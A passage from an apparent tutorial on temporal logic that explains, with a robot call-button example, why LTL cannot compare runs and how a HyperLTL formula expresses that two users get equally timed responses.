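Finally, LTL cannot compare runs. Suppose two people share the call button, and the designer wants the robot to respond equally quickly to both. *Request* does not record who pressed the button, so if the calls come at the same moments in two runs, the answers should too. HyperLTL, an extension of LTL that can refer to several runs at once, expresses this as

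∀π ∀π′ (G (request_π ↔ request_π′) → G (answer_π ↔ answer_π′)),

where π and π′ stand for any two runs of the robot. If the robot takes five steps to answer one person and fifteen to answer the other, both runs satisfy G (request → F answer), and the unequal treatment shows only when someone compares them.
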